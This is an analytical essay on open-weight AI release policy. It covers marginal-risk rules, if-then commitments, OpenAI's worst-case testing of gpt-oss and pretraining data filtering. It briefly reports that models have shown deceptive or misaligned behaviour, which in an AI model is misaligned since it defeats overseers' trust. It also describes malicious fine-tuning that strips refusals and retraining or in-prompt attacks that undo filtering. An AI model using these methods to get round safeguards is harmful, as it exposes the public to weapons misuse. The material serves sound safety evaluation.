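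Criminals are different because they attack when they can. Alexander expects hackers with open models to cause billions of dollars in damage before governments act. For biological weapons, he notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero, and that well-known agents such as anthrax and ricin are hard to use on a large scale. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An attack that would have killed one person might then kill two, and he expects that to be enough to prompt a ban.

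He also thinks that open-access advocates might be right. Open weights are the only way for people to own an AI system outright. Otherwise they would have to rent one from a company, and he compares people in that position to serfs. There are other ways to preserve that independence, but he considers them fewer and harder. He would be shocked if defenders managed to prevent even a small disaster, but he thinks the benefits are large enough to let them try.

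Despite his neutrality, he would support a good policy that happened to damage open models, provided its supporters admitted the damage. A mandatory safety test could be such a policy, so the essay is not a promise to leave open-model developers alone.

### Whether a warning would come first

Alexander's position depends on small disasters coming before large ones and on governments responding in time. The first assumption is fairly reasonable for hacking. Criminals attack often, many victims notice, and software companies can repair the flaws an attack exposes. One attack could still disrupt many hospitals at once, but the first serious attack using an open model is unlikely to be the worst possible one.

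The evidence about government reactions is mixed. Alexander cites the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of people reacting after the event. But OpenAI's closed models carried out that attack, and the White House review plan that emerged in August exempted lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). A deadly attack with an open model would probably provoke a stronger response. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) also expects a public backlash in both countries after such an incident, but treats this as a reason to agree on norms beforehand.

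Biology is the hardest case for Alexander, because one pandemic can kill more people than all previous attacks combined. A June 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, to which the post attributes about 30 million deaths. A chance of 0.1 per cent would give only 30,000 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33 per cent or a deadlier disease, so the estimate is very rough.

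Even so, the calculation shows why a quiet period would not be reassuring. If the added risk were 0.33 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without such a pandemic would be about 97 per cent. The median of zero deaths in past attacks has the same weakness, since a median is barely affected by the rare events that account for most of the expected harm.

The harm from a contagious disease can also increase in large jumps. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, but can keep growing if each infects more than one. A modest improvement in an attacker's work could therefore turn a failed attack into a pandemic. Alexander's example of anthrax avoids this problem because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person.

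A small attack might also fail to serve as a warning. If the attacker used a model on their own computer, no company would have a record of the conversation, and investigators might never learn that AI had helped. Models already public might also become more dangerous after a ban, as people found better ways to fine-tune them or connect them to other tools.

Alexander acknowledges the most serious version of this objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one after AI can double an attack's effect but before it can multiply it a thousandfold. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking will get people's attention anyway. The second answer is better, but governments might respond to hacking by improving computer security without addressing biological risks. Although waiting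 for a disaster is a defensible policy for hacking, it is a poor one for contagious weapons.

The June 2025 post nevertheless agrees with Alexander that people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against open models at this level of ability. Its author puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30 per cent and thinks open weights reduce it by helping outside researchers study AI and making the public more aware of what it can do. One commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, publishing the strongest models would help safety research less.

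But the post also calls for precautions. It recommends that companies test models seriously, remove dangerous virology data from training, and support stricter screening of DNA orders. It also says that open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half or copy and sustain themselves without human help. The author is also more worried about models that could significantly accelerate research on new biological weapons. People can check whether models meet these conditions before a disaster happens.

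### The official version of waiting for evidence

The American government adopted a similar position in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them while building the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended monitoring. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It added that a ban would limit the evidence available to researchers and regulators, which is a reason to doubt that people always learn more by waiting than by releasing models.

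NTIA recommended three steps:

1. Collect evidence about what open and closed models can do, and about the harms and benefits that follow.
2. Compare that evidence with thresholds set for each risk.
3. Act when a model crosses a threshold and the added risk substantially outweighs the added benefit.

For each risk, officials would keep a set of warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and a list of possible responses. The responses would not always involve the model. If AI could help someone make a dangerous object, for instance, the government might restrict the materials instead.

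The most useful warning signs come from closed models, since open models usually acquire the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and argued that restrictions work best if they are imposed before an ability appears in an open model. Recent measurements put the delay at about four to seven months. In that time the government would have to notice an ability in a closed model, decide how dangerous it is, choose a response and put it into effect.

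The agency also warned against simple thresholds such as the number of weights in a model. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the government's definition of a potentially dangerous model, but it did better on several benchmarks than Llama 2 70B, which was large enough to meet it. Some tools for designing biological molecules are smaller still. A threshold based on tested abilities would be harder to apply but less likely to miss small but capable models.

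NTIA recognised two serious weaknesses in its plan. Evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous ability were available. The government also lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them effectively, which is why much of NTIA's report concerns hiring experts and improving tests.

The legal powers are uncertain too. NTIA suggested that the government might use export-control law or ask Congress for new authority, but it did not examine either option in detail. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the process. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether American law treats weights as protected speech, and recommends that any licensing system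 include free-speech protections anyway. A court case over whether weights are protected could easily last longer than a runway of several months.

The Trump administration supported openness more strongly than NTIA had. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged open models, which it credited with "geostrategic value", according to FedScoop (2025). The plan also directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions or censor answers. Such a study would measure political bias, whereas NTIA mainly wanted to know how much risk open weights add. CAISI's later work with AISI on Kimi K3's hacking ability was closer to NTIA's plan.

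In November 2026 a White House official again expressed "strong support" for open weights, according to HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted the models. So the government has followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights and has carried out some of the testing. In its statements of support, it has not said what test result would lead it to change course, which NTIA's thresholds were meant to specify.

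### If this capability appears, then we do this

An if-then commitment is meant to settle that question in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, which he calls a tripwire, its developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can impose it.

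Karnofsky's main example is an attacker who wants to make a chemical, biological or other weapon of mass destruction and has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The tripwire is a model whose advice would give this attacker a substantial chance (say, more than 10 per cent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer of such a model could offer it only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer would also have to store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

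Published weights could not meet either condition with current technology. But Karnofsky does not conclude that every tripwire for closed models should also prevent open release. Some risks might justify better security at a company but not the loss of everything the public could gain from the weights. He does not settle which commitments make sense for open models.

Both sides have a reason to accept this kind of rule. People who expect the dangerous ability soon will expect the rule to require strong protections soon, while people who think the ability is decades away will expect the rule to require only testing. *Thoughts on open source AI* makes the same argument about release. Under its proposal, a developer tests a model and then publishes it if open-access advocates are right about the danger, or keeps it closed if safety advocates are right.

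The tripwire still needs a practical test. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they might give them laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute. A cheaper method is to ask the model questions that an expert adviser would need to answer. If it does badly, it is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score is much weaker evidence because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through an attack. Developers can allow for this by acting when a model comes close to the tripwire. They also have to test the model with fine-tuning and suitable tools, or they may miss what it can do.

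A rule could also depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a safety advocate's post from July 2024, considers a lag of one or two years ideal. The current lag is already shorter. If open models seemed likely to catch up, the post's author would require that defenders have access to a new model for a period before its weights are released to the public.

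Under voluntary commitments, a careful company may lose ground to a careless one. Karnofsky suggests an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a competitor that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. This protects the careful company, but the commitment may then lapse when competition is most intense. He expects that regulation and probably international coordination will eventually be necessary.

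The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). After further revisions, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version in February 2026 (*Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*). Karnofsky, who had joined the company in 2025 and led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He still thinks the old policy did some good, including making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

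Karnofsky came to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed. Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and similar weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty the "grey zone". He had expected companies to cross a fairly clear line, early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

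*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, interprets this kind of history less charitably. It argues that if people in 2020 had written conditions for a pause, they would have included deceptive or misaligned behaviour by AI. Models have since shown such behaviour, and developers have not paused. A defender of the revision could answer that a condition written in 2020 might have been a poor one, which is Karnofsky's point about binding rules. But a developer can say the same about any commitment that becomes inconvenient, so someone independent should have to approve any change to a condition that a model has already met.

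Inconclusive evidence matters even more for open weights, since the developer has to decide whether to publish before the evidence is clear. An inconclusive test allows release if the rule is to publish unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, but prevents it, possibly for years, if the rule is to wait until someone shows that the model is safe. A commitment for open models therefore has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. One reasonable answer is a fixed-length delay, after which the developer may publish unless an independent body finds specific new evidence of danger. This would give testers time while reducing the chance that a temporary delay becomes permanent.

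## OpenAI's gpt-oss: worst-case testing and release below the frontier

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. They have roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights. OpenAI had to decide whether to release them based on incomplete evidence. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as harmful as they could make it and measured what it could then do. A developer whose model passes such a test can publish the weights without limiting who downloads them.

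### How OpenAI built a worst case

Developers of earlier open models usually reported how often the model declined unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this tests the wrong version of the model, because a determined attacker will fine-tune it first. Their test, called malicious fine-tuning, assumes an attacker who knows machine learning well and can gather specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

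The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, though it kept its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, using specialised material and a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions, where players exploit a flaw or break a code to recover hidden text. They used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. OpenAI did not release either harmful version.

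OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's framework for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

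To answer the first question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already placed below High. In biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate the most an attacker could get by tricking the public version. For the second question they used three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They did not fine-tune these models for harm, so the comparison understates what attackers could already do with them. This makes gpt-oss appear to add more to attackers' capabilities than it did, which weakens the case for release.

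### What the harmful versions could do

The fine-tuned versions performed as follows:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | About the same | Better (experts scored about 20 per cent) |
| Laboratory knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 | Worse than the experts' consensus answers (80 per cent) |
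| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse (strong experts scored 54 per cent) |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Better | Worse (strong experts scored 36.4 per cent) |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Three points worse | No comparison | No expert score |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Equal, at zero without hints | No comparison | No expert score |

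Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Even after extra training on the problem, the model was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the harmful version did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

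Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, and the browser seldom helped. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That might be practical for a group searching published code on its own computers, but an intruder on a live system would probably be noticed long before making that many attempts.

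Some of these differences are too small to mean much. In the paper, the harmful version scores one point higher than o3 on laboratory knowledge that is rarely written down, while in the model card o3 scores higher. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and the margin of error on some tests was several points.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but they do not think it significantly advanced the frontier. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High in biology, so the model it published was less capable in this area than the best it was selling.

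### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, to review its method for worst-case testing. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training material on laboratory errors, created a test with unpublished procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and called six urgent. By its count, OpenAI fully implemented five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. METR concentrated on the test that uses published laboratory procedures because o3 had already passed the expert level on OpenAI's other three biology tests. Much of the case for placing these models below High therefore depended on one skill. Another recommendation was to drop the laboratory-procedures test from the criteria because it is an imperfect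 test of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

METR's sixth urgent recommendation was to define High with clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgment and had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss scored without knowing what score would have stopped the release.

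The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

This was still more scrutiny than many open models receive. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. They also object that OpenAI made its release decision without external oversight. That is fair, because although outsiders improved the test, OpenAI could have released the model even if every reviewer had been unhappy with the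 result.

### The release rule

OpenAI's reasoning implies a rule that other developers could use. Under this rule, a developer may publish a model if the most harmful version an attacker could make from it stays below a fixed level of danger and adds little to what closed and open models already allow. The second condition considers the marginal risk of the modified model, which is a stricter test than considering that of the model as released.

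The first part of the test was realistic. According to Özcan and colleagues, people published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed. A developer that had tested only the original model would have known little about the versions soon in circulation.

The comparison with closed models is less convincing because OpenAI can detect and block misuse of o3 but not of gpt-oss, so models with equal scores can pose different risks. The comparison with other open models avoids this problem.

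### How small additions accumulate

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that governments and developers should judge openness by marginal risk. A year later, Bengio and colleagues warned that small increases in risk accumulate. The testing of gpt-oss shows how quickly the baseline for measuring marginal risk can change. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and gpt-oss beat R1 on SecureBio's tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the process, and in follow-up tests they were competitive with the harmful version of gpt-oss. This strengthened the case for release, although gpt-oss had not become any safer.

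Suppose that the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, that experts consider a score of 54 or higher dangerous, and that developers are allowed to exceed the best open model by up to three points. Successive releases could then score 43, 46, 49, 52 and 55, so the fifth model would be dangerous even though no developer added more than three points. If the limit had instead been six points above the original 40, developers would have stopped after the second release.

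Measurement error makes the problem worse. If the margin of error is several points, a developer may find no significant difference between its model and the best existing one even when its model is better. Over ten successive models, these undetected improvements could add up to a large change.

An attacker can also download several models and use whichever is best at each step. OpenAI found that no single open model was consistently best across its biology tests, and treated this as evidence that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. But a new model that leads on only one task, as gpt-oss did on unpublished laboratory procedures, still gives an attacker a better option for that task.

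The marginal condition is sensible for each developer individually. If three open models can already help with an attack, withholding a fourth will hardly protect anyone, and the public loses a useful product. But every developer can reason this way, including those whose releases set the baseline.

Wallace and colleagues anticipated this objection and recommend also considering absolute risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually bring open models to the High threshold or beyond. OpenAI's rule uses that threshold as its limit. The limit constrains only developers who adopt it, and once one of them publishes a model above it, the others have less reason to stay below it. A limit shared by several developers would be harder to abandon, but they would have to agree on an external standard.

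The limit has become more important since 2025. No model in OpenAI's tests completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. By July 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network. The tests differ, but a developer who applied only the marginal condition today could publish a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

### What later tools might draw out

OpenAI could only measure the worst case with the techniques of 2025, but the weights will remain available as techniques improve. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power to work out an answer. An attacker could apply some future techniques to an old model.

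The researchers tried several ways to improve gpt-oss's performance. They had the biology version answer a question many times and took the most common answer, which did not help. They let the hacking version choose among several possible next steps and trained it on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model. None of their extra methods for hacking added more than four percentage points. This is good evidence that attackers in 2025 had no easy way to improve the model further.

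This testing is weaker evidence about later attackers, because the researchers used simple tools and fairly small training datasets, and did not try restoring the harmful documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The model also often used time poorly and stopped too early, which better software around it might correct, for instance by dividing a long task among several copies.

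METR describes another case that the test excluded. A legitimate biology company might heavily retrain gpt-oss for its own research and publish the resulting model, which an attacker could then download without paying for the retraining. The company could have more money and better data than the attacker OpenAI imagined, whose budget is in the millions.

These gaps matter less now that newer models exist, because an attacker in 2026 would probably start with a stronger open model rather than spend months improving gpt-oss. Hidden potential is a greater concern in the leading open model, especially if developers stop publishing better ones, because the old weights would then be the best starting point for years. A developer could allow for this by releasing a model only if its measured capabilities are below the danger level by a set margin. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so outsiders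 cannot tell how large a margin gpt-oss had.

### Whether safe openness means permanent inferiority

Open-access advocates have a different complaint about the rule. In a column for Mint, Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, writes that gpt-oss changed his mind about relying on open weights. He argues that if a model is safe to publish only when it is well behind the best, people who build on open models will fall steadily further behind. He fears that Indian developers would eventually have to use hosted American models, and that the companies or the American government could cut them off.

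Matthan says that OpenAI intentionally kept gpt-oss below the frontier. The company's paper says only that the harmful version scored below o3 overall and that this contributed to the decision to publish. But Matthan's objection does not depend on OpenAI's intent, because a developer who follows the rule will have to hold some models back.

How far open models fall behind depends on which part of the rule limits them. If they only have to stay below current closed models, they can keep improving, a few months behind. A fixed danger level would stop them while closed models kept improving, so the gap would grow. Matthan's prediction of a steadily widening gap follows from this fixed level, which also prevents risk from accumulating, so the two sides disagree about the most important part of the rule.

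The usual reply is that most people do not need the best model. Matthan partly accepts this, since he thinks even basic models can do a great deal in India and does not consider the problem urgent. On general science and mathematics tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI had released earlier that year. But without a browser, it answered 49 per cent of questions about people incorrectly, compared with 36 per cent for o4-mini. A business can reduce such factual errors by giving the model documents to consult.

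Some safety advocates prefer small open models. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he had hoped for one small enough to run on a standard phone, because people need open weights for that use and because smaller models carry less risk. He was glad that OpenAI had stopped at 120 billion parameters.

The reply is persuasive for summarising records or drafting letters, where a model only has to be good enough. It is less persuasive when a start-up's competitors or a security team's attackers have a better model. It also does not address Matthan's point about dependence, because a country that needs an ability available only through hosted models has to accept the host's terms.

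He proposes that India bargain for local access. American companies would run their models on Indian-controlled cloud systems and place copies in escrow with a third party, which would hand them over under agreed conditions. In return, the companies would gain access to a large market and learn from its unusually varied users. This could protect India from a sudden loss of service without making the weights public. However, small developers still could not modify the models freely, and each additional copy would be another target for thieves.

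### Meta's change of policy

Meta reached a similar arrangement after leading the American open-weight movement with its Llama models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superintelligence. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model. According to *Life After Llama*, this worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

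On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion weights, trained on the outputs of a larger one. Glimmer would normally need more than 55 gigabytes of memory, but The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta compressed it to under 20, so it can run on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants that keep data private. An open model behind the frontier can serve these ordinary uses well.

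Meta said it evaluated Glimmer under its own safety framework for open-weight releases. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists work on harmful requests, privacy, the risks of letting a model act on a user's behalf, and chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. This rating is less useful to outsiders than OpenAI's scores because it does not show how much more dangerous hostile fine-tuning made the model or how close the model was to the next risk level. A model of Glimmer's size probably needs less testing than gpt-oss-120b, but readers still have to trust Meta's judgment about that.

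Meta kept Spark closed and Glimmer open for only about two months. In August, Zuckerberg had promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's latest foundation model, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced them on 15 October. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that the stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through Meta's own service. Meta's open models are still weaker than its best closed ones, but much more capable than in August.

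Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because users can modify it and run it outside the company's controls. Meta also said the model had passed the release criteria in the company's own scaling framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026). The extra training may prevent casual misuse, but the gpt-oss experiment showed that further training can remove refusals almost completely. Meta's earlier safety report on the original Muse Spark, listed by the aggregator PulseAugur, gives the evidence behind that model's hosted launch, but this evidence is not sufficient to support an open release.

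Meta's policy may have more to do with business than with safety. The Indian Express says Meta moved to closed models because it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company has an obvious commercial reason to sell its best model and give away the next best. The compromise is easier to sustain when developers can follow it without losing much money. But the gap between the open and closed models may then reflect the market rather than any measurement of danger. When competitors publish stronger models, a company has less commercial reason to hold back its own, whether or not the risk has changed.

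In October, Meta was already behind one such competitor in coding. On a coding test in Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85, although Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using tools. By the marginal condition, the release added little to what open models could already do in coding. To judge whether the same was true of biology or hacking, outsiders would need results from a deliberately harmful version of the model, like those OpenAI published for gpt-oss.

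## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Under the rule OpenAI followed for gpt-oss, a developer has to hold back a model if an attacker could make it too dangerous. The developer might still be able to publish the weights if it leaves the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Open-access advocates would give up less than under most other compromises, because users would keep the usual benefits of downloading a model and lose only its help with a few subjects, such as how to make a virus spread more easily.

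The compromise depends on tamper resistance, the effort needed to undo a safeguard once someone has the weights. Researchers usually measure it by retraining the model on the missing subject and recording how many training steps (updates to the weights) or tokens (words or pieces of words) this takes, or how much the computing costs.

### Why refusals and unlearning fail

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, and Özcan and colleagues found thousands of versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face with the refusals removed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also accidentally weaken refusals. Some of the paper's contributors work for Z.ai, so at least one leading open developer accepts that refusals are fragile.

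Another approach, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but it has mostly failed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reviews attacks that restored the knowledge with a few steps of retraining. The usual explanation is that unlearning suppresses the knowledge without removing it. Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the weights never contain the knowledge, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning.

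### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main public test of filtering for open models. Most of the researchers worked at the UK's AISI or at EleutherAI, a research group that has published open models for years and later signed the July 2026 letter. EleutherAI's involvement suggests that some open-access advocates would accept filtering as a compromise, although the letter contains no request for it.

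The researchers wanted to remove text about biological threats from a very large collection of documents without paying for an expensive model to read all of it. They worked in stages:

1. They used an existing model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons.
2. A simple program searched the training data for those terms. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
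3. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scored the remaining documents. The researchers removed those that scored above a set threshold.

The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model. The researchers trained several models from scratch, including one on unfiltered data, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the listed terms. This removed 8.4 per cent of the main collection and 9.4 per cent of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. A milder version used the classifier on the smaller collection and removed about 5 per cent of it.

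For comparison, the researchers also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. They tested all the models with public multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions were too easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a harder version, where the model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall decline on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

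The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as those with only circuit breaking. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for open models because many businesses fine-tune them for harmless purposes.

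### How much protection this gives

Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier safeguards withstood, but running them is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

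They think the data would be harder to get. The dataset they used for the attack, together with related datasets and tests, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and real weapon instructions would require scarcer expertise. This is a serious obstacle for an amateur working alone. But only one capable person has to overcome it, since a harmful version of a model can spread to many users once someone has made it, as Tse and colleagues point out. Filtering therefore protects best against amateurs, and that protection lasts only until someone publishes a restored copy.

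An attacker can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but retraining removed the circuit breaking. No combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplying the facts in the prompt.

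The researchers reply that a model that repeats a paper adds little, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a long project, where a model might compare dozens of papers and explain them to someone with no training in biology. The multiple-choice questions did not test a model's ability to do this.

The 6.9-billion-weight models were also weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the standard biology questions correctly, and did not train any model to hold a conversation. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remained. The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats, hoping to make the subject harder to relearn, but this often improved the filtered models' scores.

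### Later tests of filtering

Three studies from 2026 repeated the basic result, but two of them also found that retraining could undo filtering cheaply.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, so that a useful document could stay in the training data without its dangerous parts. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged biology less than filtering whole documents. The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.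 They could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers the concern that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

At the Swiss university EPFL, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made the model worse at medicine during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to predict the removed medical documents less well. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The results for their largest model, with about a billion weights, were as follows:

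| Method | Increase in error on medical questions | Increase in error on biology questions | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

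The attack took about 20 times longer with suppression than with filtering alone, and the extra loss in biology performance was fairly small. The advantage was only three to fourteen times in smaller models, so the method may improve further with size. But two million tokens is still very little text. That number is not directly comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical papers is a different task from answering questions about them, and some of the recovery may come from learning how such papers are written.

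Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of ordinary text. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and the training data for two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already leaves out many viruses. The researchers trained their own models of up to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly affected how well they did on other proteins.

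Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability for at most about $80. The data barrier that O'Brien and colleagues rely on hardly exists here, because most of the sequences are public. Attackers might recover part of the ability without them. Training a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins alone closed 63 per cent of its original gap on viral proteins, though only 33 per cent on a fresh set of tests.

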